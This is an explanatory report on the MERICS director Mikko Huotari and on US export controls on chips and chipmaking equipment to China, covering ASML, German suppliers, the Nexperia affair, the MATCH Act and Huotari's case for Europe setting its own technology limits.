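# Mikko Huotari on US–China technology rivalry, semiconductors and export controls

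## Huotari, MERICS and the US chip controls since 2018

Mikko Huotari directs the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, and writes about how Europe should deal with the contest between the United States and China over advanced technology. Huotari studied in Freiburg, Nanjing and Shanghai and holds a doctorate from Freiburg, according to the official MERICS biography, *Mikko Huotari*. In August 2018, Stiftung Mercator, the private foundation behind the institute, promoted Huotari from head of the foreign relations programme to deputy director under Frank Pieke, a China scholar from Leiden (Stiftung Mercator, 2018). Pieke resigned over what MERICS called "differences in opinion about the strategic development" of the institute, and Huotari took over on 1 February 2020. Since January 2026, Huotari has also sat on a German commission on economic relations with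 China, according to a speaker biography from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

Stiftung Mercator founded MERICS in 2013 and remains its main funder, providing 52.6% of a budget of just under €4 million in 2024, according to MERICS's *Transparency*. The institute's entry in the German lobby register, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), puts the foundation's 2025 contribution at about €2.14 million and the German Foreign Office's at up to €470,000, with smaller grants from the German research ministry, the British Foreign Office and the European Commission. Several of these funders have a stake in the policies Huotari comments on, though MERICS states that clients, partners and members have no influence on its results. On 22 March 2021, China imposed an entry ban on MERICS in reply to EU sanctions over Xinjiang. The bans covered ten individuals and four entities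 in total, according to the European Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*. In Table.Media's *Mikko Huotari* (2023), Huotari still saw no prospect of staff travelling to China. Beijing relaxed the ban at least partly in July 2025, when Huotari made a first trip back.

### Why chips became the target

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, which run an enormous number of simple calculations in parallel for weeks. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do this far faster than ordinary processors, and the Californian company Nvidia dominates the market for them. A country with older chips can still train models, but it needs more chips, more electricity and more time for the same result. Advanced chips can also run simulations for weapons design, which makes them dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. This is why the dispute over chips became a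 dispute about national security.

No country makes these chips alone. Engineers design them with software that comes almost entirely from US firms, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. To print the circuits, TSMC and its rivals need lithography machines, which project patterns onto silicon with ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML leads this market and is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print coarser circuits, though manufacturers can use them to make fairly fine ones. Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, estimates that ASML's machines help make roughly 90% of all semiconductors.

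A step like this is a chokepoint, because so few firms control it that a buyer denied access cannot proceed. The United States has several. It supplies 42% of the world's chipmaking equipment and nearly all the design tools, according to SWP's *New US Export Controls* (2023), a paper from a foreign-policy institute in Berlin. CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, names the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as holders of other key chokepoints and concludes that the United States can achieve only a limited amount by acting alone. Most of the friction with Europe comes from this limit.

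### From ZTE to Huawei, 2018 to 2020

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to sell listed goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for dual-use items. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination country, the buyer and the intended use. For some buyers, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which in practice means it refuses the licence.

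Export controls drew little attention in US policy until early 2018, when the first Trump administration cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that had sold equipment containing US technology to Iran and North Korea. ZTE could not survive without American parts. Trump lifted the order after a deal with Xi Jinping, so presidents were already bargaining over export controls in 2018. Later that year Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, the legal basis for nearly all US controls since. It lets the government impose controls without other countries and tells the Commerce Department to identify "emerging and foundational" technologies to control. It also urges officials to consider dropping controls that other countries do not adopt, on the reasoning that these rarely work for long.

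At first the administration relied mainly on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. The department added the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua in October 2018, after allegations that it had stolen designs from the US firm Micron, and the telecoms and smartphone company Huawei in May 2019. Huawei was much harder to cut off, because American suppliers stood to lose tens of billions of dollars in sales and telephone networks around the world ran on Huawei equipment that needed servicing. The government therefore issued a temporary licence that let some shipments continue. Meanwhile, factories outside the United States supplied what American ones could not. SWP notes that US firms now had a reason to move production abroad, since they could then sell to Huawei legally.

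Washington responded by restricting foreign-made chips based on the US technology used to make them. In May 2020, TechCentral reported at the time, the Commerce Department amended an existing rule to cover chips that foreign manufacturers made for Huawei with certain US software and technology. Huawei could still buy finished chips designed by other companies, so in August the department extended the licence requirement to chips made with US technology generally, as TechCentral also reported. Barkin (2020), in *Export Controls and the US-China Tech War*, a paper for MERICS that March, had already described a shift from defensive to more offensive tools and warned that it could become a new source of tension with Europe.

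### How a US rule reaches a European factory

The amended rule was a foreign direct product rule, which extends US licence requirements to certain goods made abroad with US technology or software. A company in, say, Dresden that wants to know whether it is affected has to work through roughly these steps:

1. Did the company make the product directly from US technology or software of a listed kind, or in a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology?
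2. Is the product going to a country, a use or a buyer that the rule names?
3. Does an exemption apply, for instance because the company's own government has adopted matching controls?

If the first two answers are yes and the third is no, the product falls under US law, even if it contains no American parts and never enters the United States. The company must apply to BIS for a licence, and if BIS refuses, the sale is illegal under that law. Almost every chip factory uses US equipment, so for chips the first answer is nearly always yes and the outcome depends on the second. The exemption gives other governments a reason to join US controls. When 37 countries joined the United States in controlling exports to Russia in 2022, Washington exempted them from the direct product rule it had applied to Russia.

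Few European firms would ignore the US rules, though in theory they could. Breaking them can lead to heavy fines, criminal charges against individual managers and the loss of US supplies. Institut Montaigne published a paper on an April 2025 workshop attended by thirteen compliance specialists from ten European chip companies and research organisations. Teer reports that the industry's representatives expect to comply with any future US control, whatever the EU says.

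The de minimis rule depends instead on what a product contains. It brings a foreign-made good under US control once the good's share of controlled US content passes a threshold, ordinarily 25% for most countries, including China. US content counts as controlled only if it would itself need a licence for the destination in question.

Suppose a European manufacturer sells a chipmaking machine to a Chinese factory for €100 million, and €10 million of that is controlled US content. That share is 10%, so under a 25% threshold the machine is outside BIS's control on this test. It would remain so even if the manufacturer replaced another €15 million of European parts with controlled American ones. The manufacturer's own government may still require a licence.

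With a 0% threshold, the same 10% American share means the manufacturer needs a US licence for the whole €100 million machine. Reducing the share to 1% would make no difference. The manufacturer could avoid the requirement only by removing every controlled American component, which for a complex machine may take years of redesign or may be impossible. Since October 2023, US regulations have set a zero threshold for certain lithography machines bound for advanced chip production, unless the exporting country controls those machines itself.

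The two tests are independent, so the example machine, at 10%, falls below the 25% threshold but can still be covered by a direct product rule because of how the manufacturer designed or built it. Both tests also give firms a reason to stop buying American products. SWP calls this "designing out" and cites satellites, where the United States adopted stricter controls than everyone else in 1999 and its market share fell from 73% to 25% within a decade. Other changes in the satellite business may have contributed to the drop, but the US government itself concluded that the controls had damaged its space industry without protecting anything.

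### The rules of 7 October 2022

Until 2022 Washington had mostly targeted particular companies. In September of that year Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in foundational technologies. Three weeks later the administration issued rules aimed at China's capabilities as a whole.

The rules required a licence to supply China with advanced chips for AI and supercomputers, including chips made abroad, which new direct product rules covered. They also required one for the equipment used to make advanced chips, and for the software and technology used to design and produce them. US citizens and residents could no longer support advanced chip production in China without permission, even as employees of a foreign firm. ASML responded by barring its American employees from China projects. The rules also tightened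 restrictions on 28 Chinese companies already on the Entity List. BIS phased in the measures in four stages up to April 2023, according to PRIO's *The US Declares Chip-War on China*.

Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, judged that the rules were meant to "fatally undermine" China's ability to manufacture chips. SWP gives a milder account, stressing that officials took 139 pages to confine the controls to the most advanced chips and spare the mature ones that China could already make. Both accounts can be right, because the rules covered a narrow range of products but a very broad range of customers. A Chinese hospital or online shop wanting a top-end AI chip now faced the same licence requirement as an army laboratory.

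The next rounds of controls mostly closed loopholes. Nvidia had designed slower chips for China that stayed just within the 2022 limits, and in October 2023 BIS revised the limits to cover them. Nvidia then designed an even weaker chip, the H20. The 2023 rules also extended licensing to 43 more countries (ECIPE, 2024) and introduced controls based on where a buyer has its headquarters, so that a Chinese company could no longer avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary elsewhere. In December 2024 the Biden administration added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors depend on.

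### Bargaining with Beijing, 2025 and 2026

In early 2023, SWP researchers found it striking that China had barely retaliated. They suspected that Beijing did not want to frighten off foreign investors. Teer recounts that from August 2023 Beijing gradually introduced its own export controls on critical minerals. The first covered gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls, China banned the sale of both metals to the United States. In 2025 it used such controls on a far larger scale.

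The second Trump administration at first tightened the controls, stopping sales of the H20 in the first half of 2025. In May it warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export controls, then softened the statement and dropped a reference to use "anywhere in the world", Fortune (2025) reported. Chinese officials said the move could endanger trade talks, according to Semafor's *China warns US chip curbs could derail trade talks* (2025). By then China had leverage from its own export controls. It mines about 70% of the world's rare earths, which are used in motors, magnets and weapons, and from April it restricted their export so sharply that American factories ran short.

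Washington eased its controls by letting Nvidia sell the H20 again in return for 15% of the revenue. In the autumn it tried again to tighten them with the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed ones. On 9 October Beijing responded with a much wider set of rare-earth controls that, like American rules, applied to foreign firms. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, and China suspended its October controls for twelve months. In December Trump offered China the H200, a considerably more powerful chip than the H20, in return for 25% of each sale.

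GMF's *Watching China in Europe* (2025) describes the signal that US national security measures are negotiable as the real concession at Busan. This is hard to dispute. A licence that the government sells for a share of revenue is difficult to defend as a security measure, and allies who gave up sales at Washington's request will have noticed. Staffing and political intervention also help explain the erratic course of US policy. In Institut Montaigne's *Three Questions to Emily Benson* (2025), Emily Benson of the consultancy Minerva Technology Futures counted 218 people at BIS for some 30,000 licence applications, and said that politicians now make decisions that technical staff used to make. Benson did not expect any relief for Europe, and forecast more rules that reach beyond US borders, often with immediate effect.

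Trump's trip to Beijing in 2026 revived the worry that he would trade away technology controls, this time for sales of American farm products, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles. Any account of the controls in force in late 2026 is therefore somewhat uncertain. The Export Control Reform Act has no expiry date. At the end of 2025, the Entity List, the direct product rules and the licence requirements for the most advanced chips and chipmaking tools were all in force, with paid exceptions for the H20 and H200, and there is no clear evidence of a repeal since. The main uncertainty is the Affiliates Rule, whose suspension was due to end in November 2026, at about the same time as China's. It is unclear whether the two governments extended the suspensions.

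### What Huotari and MERICS made of it

Huotari has published relatively few comments on these measures, mostly in joint texts. The earliest is *Decoupling*, a January 2021 report by Cañada Amela, Groot Haar and colleagues, with Huotari among nine co-authors from MERICS and the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China. They concluded that the trade war had largely failed to drive companies home, while the technology war was doing real damage to firms and economies. Decoupling here means a broad separation of two economies or technology systems. Huotari presented the findings with the Chamber's president, Jörg Wuttke, in a Chamber podcast (2021). At that time, before the October 2022 rules, the main evidence was Huawei.

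Huotari, Manuel and Ruge (2023) addressed the new controls in *Bridging the Gap*, a text they edited for a group of Americans and Europeans and published in February 2023. It records a consensus, so its views are not simply Huotari's. The group saw "a sea change in America's overall approach to technological relations with China". It complained that Washington's habit of acting "more or less unilaterally" undermined a common approach and gave Beijing openings to divide the allies. But it also credited Washington with securing close cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan. These judgements are compatible because the United States acted first, in October 2022, and reportedly reached a deal with those two governments in January 2023.

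Huotari's position is clearest in *Six priorities for “de-risking” EU relations with China*, an article of 24 March 2023 written with the MERICS analyst Grzegorz Stec. The two described a US "doctrine change" that sought to undercut China's high-tech capabilities. They wrote that Beijing had responded by pushing harder for self-reliance, and that the EU risked "being caught in the middle". They correctly expected more unilateral measures from Biden. They did not call the American controls wrong, and they wanted Europe to sharpen its own controls. They objected to Europe's passivity, writing that "waiting for guidance or pressure from Washington is not a responsible option". No statement by Huotari could be found on the H20 and H200 sales, the Affiliates Rule or the de minimis thresholds.

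Huotari's colleagues Arcesati and Hmaidi responded to the rules in October 2022, within weeks of their publication, in *Industry, allies and partners face tough choices as US-China tech war escalates*. They too spoke of a sea change, because the Biden administration seemed to be abandoning its promise of a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few items with clear military uses, in order to slow China down in general. They expected the controls to do serious damage to the Chinese chip industry. Over the longer term, though, they thought the controls might strengthen China's drive to build its own supply chain, and that the world "could end up being split into two separate semiconductor ecosystems", with Europe tempted to belong to both.

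Four years on, that warning looks about half right. Hmaidi (2024), in *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain*, found Huawei trying to integrate the country's entire chip supply chain. RUSI's *Huawei's 'Spare Tyre 2.0' and the Limits of US Sanctions* cites a reported plan to reach 70% self-sufficiency by 2028 with 2,000 other Chinese firms, though this is a target rather than a result. Trade between China and the West has also continued. At the end of 2025, Chinese factories still relied on ASML machines, European chip manufacturers still depended on Chinese customers, and Nvidia was lobbying to sell China more. The separation has gone furthest in AI chips, where the controls have the most effect, and much less far in the ordinary chips used in cars and washing machines.

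Arcesati and Hmaidi also wrote in 2022 that Washington can enforce its direct product rules only with the help of allied governments, and that some US technologies have European and East Asian alternatives. This point got less attention but has held up better. ASML expected the October rules to have little effect because its machines contained so little American technology. The surest way for the United States to keep those machines out of China was to persuade the Dutch government to block them.

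## How US pressure reaches the Netherlands and Germany

American officials had already tried persuasion in 2019, when ASML wanted to ship a single EUV machine to China. They first looked for a way to block the sale under US law, but Reuters reported in January 2020 that a Commerce Department audit had found too little American content in the machine to reach the 25% threshold of the de minimis rule. That left the decision to the Dutch government, which issues ASML's export licences.

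### Four means of pressure

Washington presses its allies in four ways. One is a diplomatic request for the allied government to refuse a licence or write a new rule under its own law. The ally makes the decision, but its company loses the sale and Beijing blames its government. Washington often shares intelligence along with the request. An ally that acts on this intelligence has to trust an American judgement about what a Chinese buyer will do with a machine, and usually cannot show the evidence to its own parliament.

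A threat to use extraterritorial rules leaves an ally less choice. US officials warn that unless the ally matches American controls, the Commerce Department will require its companies to obtain US licences under the foreign direct product rule. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported such a warning, aimed at ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron, and ASML's shares fell by about a tenth in a day. The new US rules issued that December exempted the Netherlands and Japan. Legislation gives allies the same choice but sets a deadline, and it also binds the American officials they would otherwise bargain with.

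Germann, Rolf and colleagues (2024), in *A Chip War Made in Germany?*, write that the Netherlands and Japan agreed to follow US sanctions, while talks with Germany, South Korea and Taiwan had not yet produced formal deals. Some Korean and Taiwanese companies appeared to be cutting back in China before anyone ordered them to.

### ASML's licences, 2018 to 2025

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly the chip manufacturer SMIC. EUV machines were already on the international list of dual-use items, so the Netherlands could stop the delivery without a new law by letting the licence lapse. According to Reuters, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch, and during a visit to the White House in July 2019 Prime Minister Mark Rutte received an intelligence report on what China could do with ASML's technology. The licence had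 just expired, and the government did not renew it. At the end of 2025, ASML had still not shipped an EUV machine to China.

Exports of DUV machines were harder to stop. The most capable ones, called immersion machines, shine light through a film of water to print finer circuits. A factory can use them to print circuits almost as fine as EUV can by exposing the same layer several times, which is how SMIC made the processor for a Huawei phone in 2023. The international list did not cover these machines, so after the October 2022 rules Washington needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to write their own controls.

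Officials from the three governments reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023 but published no text. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, outlined it to parliament on 8 March in a letter that named neither China nor ASML. The resulting rule took effect on 1 September 2023 and required a Dutch licence to export the newer immersion models outside the EU.

The paper that Huotari co-edited that February credited Washington for this cooperation. In an article published sixteen days after Schreinemacher's letter, Huotari and Stec complained about waiting for American pressure. The Dutch record fits that complaint fairly well, because American lobbying came before both the EUV decision and the DUV rule.

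The Dutch rule of 2023 left out two older immersion models, the 1970i and 1980i, and in October of that year Washington imposed its own controls on their sale to advanced Chinese chip factories. ASML then had to apply to the US government for licences for some machines and to the Dutch government for others. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its licence requirement to the two older models, which moved those applications from Washington to The Hague. From April 2025 it also controlled more types of measuring and inspection equipment. The Dutch government had regained authority over the older machines, but American officials had largely chosen which machines it would decide on. Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, describes a relationship that "mostly bent to US pressure".

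### Machines ASML has already sold

A ban on new machines does not affect the ones already running in Chinese factories. The Vandenberg Coalition, an American policy group, says in its *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) that China has imported hundreds of immersion machines from the Netherlands and that they need constant servicing from ASML. ASML supplies engineers, spare parts and software updates. The October 2022 rules had pulled American staff out of advanced Chinese factories, but ASML could still send employees of other nationalities.

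US officials pressed The Hague on this through 2024. That August, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would probably let some of ASML's servicing licences lapse at the end of the year. Whatever the government did fell short of what Washington wanted, since *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) still listed "servicing" among the loopholes to close.

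A servicing ban could reduce China's present chip output, because existing production lines would gradually decline without spare parts, whereas a sales ban only limits growth. It would also force ASML to abandon customers who bought their machines legally, and give Chinese engineers a strong reason to learn the repairs themselves. It is a much more hostile step than refusing a future sale, which a government can do fairly quietly.

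### Zeiss, Trumpf and the German chokepoint firms

ASML assembles its machines from parts that other companies make, and two of its most important suppliers are German. Zeiss makes the lenses and mirrors, and Trumpf makes the laser that heats droplets of tin in EUV machines until they give off ultraviolet light. Zeiss alone accounts for over 25% of ASML's costs, according to a figure that Germann and colleagues cite. Neither supplier normally needs a German licence to send parts to ASML, because most dual-use items move freely within the EU. ASML then exports the finished machine from Europe under a Dutch licence, so the Dutch government makes the decision and faces China's anger, even though the product is partly German.

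The Dutch government tried and failed to persuade Germany to agree to a joint response. Germany had little incentive to join because China is its most important trading partner, and German ministers could avoid taking a public position on ASML as long as the Dutch licence settled the matter.

Some German firms do hold positions of their own in the chip supply chain. To identify them, Germann and colleagues started from a survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, which looked for steps where Chinese companies have little or no capacity. The list included eleven German firms, but not Trumpf. Siemens is one of four companies that together own over 95% of chip design software. Siltronic ranks fourth in the world in silicon wafers, the discs on which manufacturers build chips. Vistec has more than 90% of the market for chipmaking tools that draw circuits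 with an electron beam, a possible though still immature alternative to ASML's machines.

The researchers then examined Siemens, the chemicals and materials company Merck, and SÜSS MicroTec, a small toolmaker. They used commercial databases and annual reports to trace each firm's American subsidiaries, suppliers, customers and technology. All three depended heavily on the United States, which should have made them quick to comply. Yet all three delayed, either by waiting for a direct order from US officials or by shifting operations to reduce their legal exposure.

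Germann and colleagues propose that the reason for this is "secondary exposure", meaning exposure through the firms' customers. German chip companies are closely tied to the German car industry, which has invested heavily in China and would be an easy target for retaliation. The firms' own sales to China do not explain this well, since in at least two of the three cases they were a modest share of revenue. Germany's chip equipment exports to China are also small. Japan's are nearly ten times as large, and the Netherlands' nearly three times.

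The explanation is plausible, but three cases cannot prove it. The researchers chose listed companies partly because data on them were available, which excluded Trumpf, a family firm. The study also does not rule out the simpler explanation that Berlin had not told these companies to stop. Raith, another German toolmaker, kept selling electron-beam equipment to China after Japan put the technology on its control list in 2023. A Japanese competitor would have needed a licence for the same sale.

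### Nexperia, 2025

The car industry's exposure became obvious in the autumn of 2025. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that go into almost every car. Washington had put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 the Affiliates Rule extended the Entity List restrictions to Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government used emergency powers to take control of Nexperia, alleging that its chief executive had improperly moved assets out of the company.

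Dutch court documents later showed that US officials had told The Hague in June that Nexperia's chief executive would almost certainly have to leave if the company wanted an exemption from the American restrictions. The documents do not prove that this condition caused the takeover, and the Dutch economy minister denied acting under US pressure.

Beijing retaliated by blocking shipments from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Huotari's MERICS colleague Arcesati (2026) recounts in *EU*, a chapter for a network of European think tanks, that this hurt because the company relied on China to test and package some 70–80% of the wafers it made. Companies from Volkswagen to Bosch had to cut or suspend production. Much of the harm from the Dutch government's decision therefore fell on German factories, which is close to what the study of German firms had predicted, although the trigger here was a takeover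 and not an export control. The pressure eased after the Busan meeting, and The Hague suspended its order in November.

Arcesati treats the affair mainly as a warning about Europe's growing dependence on China for ordinary chips, and cites an article that Huotari wrote with Jacob Gunter on the wider "China shock" to European industry. Arcesati also writes that Washington once helped Europe reduce its dependence on China, "sometimes by unilaterally pressuring Europeans", and is now coercing its allies. Arcesati adds that tighter European export controls may look badly timed while the United States is making technology concessions to Beijing.

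### How the controls changed trade

American toolmakers also argue that controls which bind them but not their foreign rivals hand those rivals the Chinese market. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) is the best available test of this. The three economists, from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, used monthly exports of 32 categories of chip-related goods from the United States, the EU and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024. They identified four rounds of US controls on sales to China as a whole, between June 2020 and November 2023. For each round, they compared exports of the affected goods to China with trade that the controls did not touch. They used the gap that opened up between the two to estimate the controls' effect.

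| Exports to China | Estimated effect of the US controls |
|---|---|
| Chips from the United States | −21% |
| Chipmaking equipment from the United States | no statistically significant change |
| Chipmaking equipment from all the other economies | +66.2% on average |
| Chipmaking equipment from the EU | +139% |
| Chipmaking equipment from Japan | +65% |

The average increase for the other economies was about $11.45 billion compared with a typical year before the controls. Taiwan was the exception, as its exports of both chips and equipment fell. The rise in equipment sales appeared after about eight months and persisted. It was much larger after the November 2023 round (74.2%) than after the October 2022 round (28%).

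These results support only part of the American complaint. European and Japanese suppliers clearly gained, but the study did not detect a loss of equipment sales by US firms, so US firms mostly missed out on growth. The figures also do not prove that European machines replaced American ones, because customs categories combine machines that need a licence with machines that do not. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that China was buying in anticipation of tighter restrictions. This fits ASML's accounts, in which China made up 49% of machine sales in the first quarter of 2024, just after the newer immersion models had become hard to get. The study's data stop in August 2024, a month before the Netherlands extended its controls to older immersion models.

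Bonnet and colleagues conclude that governments may do better to coordinate their export controls. Members of Congress have decided to use coercion to close the gap between different countries' controls.

### The MATCH Act

After years of requests, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to adopt export controls equivalent to American ones. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply the American controls to their companies. *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, notes that the test of equivalence covers servicing as well as sales. The bill would ban exports of DUV lithography systems to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted in the law itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export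 discretion*. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors, five from each party. The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, including the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer.

In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Ricketts argues that Beijing uses front companies to evade the present patchwork of rules, and that controlling US firms more strictly than allied ones puts "American companies last". The executive, rather than Congress, has traditionally controlled exports, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that the MATCH Act would make the controls very hard to change. After the H20 and H200 deals, some legislators may well see that as an advantage. The Dutch would have more predictable rules, but the US administration would have much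 less to offer them in negotiations.

ASML has the most to lose. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk. By late June, Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington twice in a short period, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left the second round of talks irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). By then the MATCH Act had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

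The dispute became urgent in November, when congressional negotiators discussed attaching the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than sixty years, so anything in it is very likely to become law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported on 18 November that the Dutch government had told Politico the act's reach was unacceptable between partners. On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the act went "way too far" and that the first priority was to get it out of the defence bill. If Congress passed it anyway, the Netherlands would ask the administration not to enforce it, but this is a weak fallback because the law would oblige the Commerce Department to act.

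The Hague also took the matter to the EU, which it had earlier failed to do with Berlin. Sjoerdsma raised it with the other EU trade ministers on 30 November. The Commission and major EU countries backed the Dutch, and officials in Brussels began to consider retaliation, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026). dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) reported that the EU said it shared the American security goal but warned against coercive measures. The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026) sums up the European position on controls as "agreed not imposed".

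The trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, called Europe's export controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). This seems to conflict with the 139% increase that the Commission's own economists estimated, but Šefčovič could be right if leakage means controlled machines reaching China without a licence. The American sponsors object to sales that European rules allow. Both sides agree on the facts of those sales but disagree about who should decide whether to allow them.

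In early December the Dutch parliament took the unusual step of writing directly to Congress to warn that the act could undermine the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). On 2 December, in Paris, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and promised to raise it at the G20 summit in Miami. President Emmanuel Macron, standing alongside him, said Europe "must show solidarity when a member state is subjected to economic pressure". Chen (2026) takes both quotations from Reuters in *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If the act becomes law before the end of December with the 150-day period intact, the Netherlands will have until roughly May 2027 to match the American controls.

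## Huotari's case for a European position

Huotari proposed a response to this kind of pressure three years before the MATCH Act. In their 2023 article, Huotari and Stec treated ASML as a cautionary case because the Dutch government had handled American demands "in limited coordination with the rest of the EU". They wanted the EU to decide for itself, before Washington asks, which technology it is willing to share with China.

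### The argument

Huotari has not laid the case out formally, but one can piece it together from that article, from testimony to a Bundestag committee in April 2024 and from an opinion piece of March 2025. It runs roughly as follows:

1. China's technology policy threatens European industry and European security.
2. Europe shares many of Washington's security concerns, but it does not share the aim of holding back Chinese technology in general, and it wants to keep most of its trade.
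3. Washington and Beijing both make rules that bind European companies. If Europe has no position of its own, those rules decide the matter.
4. Moving closer to China would not give Europe more freedom.
5. No member state carries enough weight alone.

The conclusion is that the EU should set its own limits on technology ties with China and coordinate with the United States from there.

The industrial threat comes from Chinese factories that displace European ones. Huotari's 2025 opinion piece, *A new German strategy toward China*, calls this a "China shock 2.0", and Chatham House's *‘China shock 2.0’ and Europe’s industrial future* (2026) addresses the same problem, high-technology goods made cheaply and at scale. Export controls can do little about it, because the problem is what China sells. They do matter for security, and here Huotari cites Chinese drone deliveries to Russia and espionage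 against German companies. Arcesati, in *Avoiding a race to the bottom*, puts China's 2024 shipments of especially sensitive dual-use items to Russia at more than $4 billion. Arcesati adds that Xi's merging of civilian and military industry makes it ever harder to tell where European technology ends up.

Bartsch, Fix and colleagues (2025) address the second premise in *Staying focused*, a MERICS report for the Munich Security Conference. They explain that the two sides differ because Europeans see Russia as the threat to their existence, while Americans plan their defence around China. In the report's chapter on technology, Arcesati and Hmaidi find no consensus among EU governments that keeping China technologically behind should be the goal.

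Huotari's testimony is closer to the European mainstream than to Washington's position. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 72. Sitzung* (2024), Huotari told the committee that most economic ties with China are unproblematic, citing an estimate of 85% from the Rhodium Group, a research firm. He said that consumer goods needed no intervention and that Germany should try to stop its exports to China from falling.

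This fits Huotari's use of the word de-risking, which for him and Stec means limiting Europe's vulnerability both to disruptions that Beijing causes and to "China-related geopolitical tensions". A sudden American rule that stops a Dutch company from servicing its machines is also a China-related tension, so on this reading Europe has to protect itself against some of Washington's decisions as well as Beijing's.

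Huotari's argument is mainly about who decides Europe's export controls. He could accept a list that closely resembled the American one if Europe drew it up independently. In these texts he names no chip, machine or performance limit at which Europe should refuse a sale, so they would be of little help to a licensing officer in The Hague assessing a particular application.

### The six priorities of 2023

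Huotari and Stec organised their programme under six headings, only two of which deal directly with technology controls.

| Priority | What it would require of the EU | Bearing on technology and export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Manage the divergence with China | State red lines, such as Chinese military support for Russia, and answer Beijing's offers jointly | Indirect |
| Use and extend the defensive instruments | Apply existing rules on investment screening, coercion and foreign subsidies everywhere; map China-related risks to find gaps | Partial, through screening of Chinese investments |
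| Take a coordinated but independent approach to high technology | Sharpen export controls on critical emerging technologies, add narrow checks on investment abroad, strengthen key industries | Direct |
| Reduce dependence on Chinese raw materials | Mine, process and recycle more in Europe, buy jointly, find other suppliers | Indirect, by weakening China's means of retaliation |
| Prepare for a conflict over Taiwan | Draw up contingency plans and deterrent measures with partners | Indirect, since Taiwan makes most advanced chips |
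| Coordinate with the United States and others | Settle what Europe does and does not want to do with Washington; work with Japan and the G7 | Direct |

The high-technology priority requires the most from governments. Huotari and Stec thought that Brussels and some capitals had begun to adjust, with new guidelines for universities and sharper export controls, but that the measures were too weak. They proposed adding outbound investment screening, or government checks on what European companies invest in abroad. Such checks address the risk that a firm passes on know-how by funding a laboratory or start-up in China, without shipping any export-controlled goods. They also wanted governments to define, in close consultation with industry, how far cooperation with China on AI, biotechnology and clean technology should go.

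Huotari and Stec listed raw materials separately, but in practice the high-technology priority depends on them. At the time, China supplied more than 90% of the rare earths that the EU needed for green technology. A government that restricts chip equipment while its factories rely on Chinese magnets gives China an obvious way to retaliate. Huotari and Stec warned Europe to prepare for retaliation, but they did not say which of the two tasks should come first or estimate what retaliation might cost.

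### After Trump's return

The opinion piece appeared in English on 3 March 2025, six weeks into Trump's second term, and addressed the incoming German government. In 2023 Huotari and Stec had hoped Germany's forthcoming China strategy would inspire other member states. By 2025 Huotari thought another policy paper would help nobody, and that Berlin had failed to act in the more European way it had promised.

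Huotari's view of the United States had also worsened. American rules on AI chips were creating "a whole new global power architecture", Chinese countermeasures were pushing the two technology systems further apart, and Europe was "becoming trapped in the middle". Trump's dismantling of the post-war order was not in Germany's interest. Huotari still ruled out "mercantilist equidistance", meaning staying midway between the two powers for the sake of trade, because of shared strategic interests and Europe's security needs. Huotari wrote that deeper relations with China would no longer widen Germany's room for manoeuvre.

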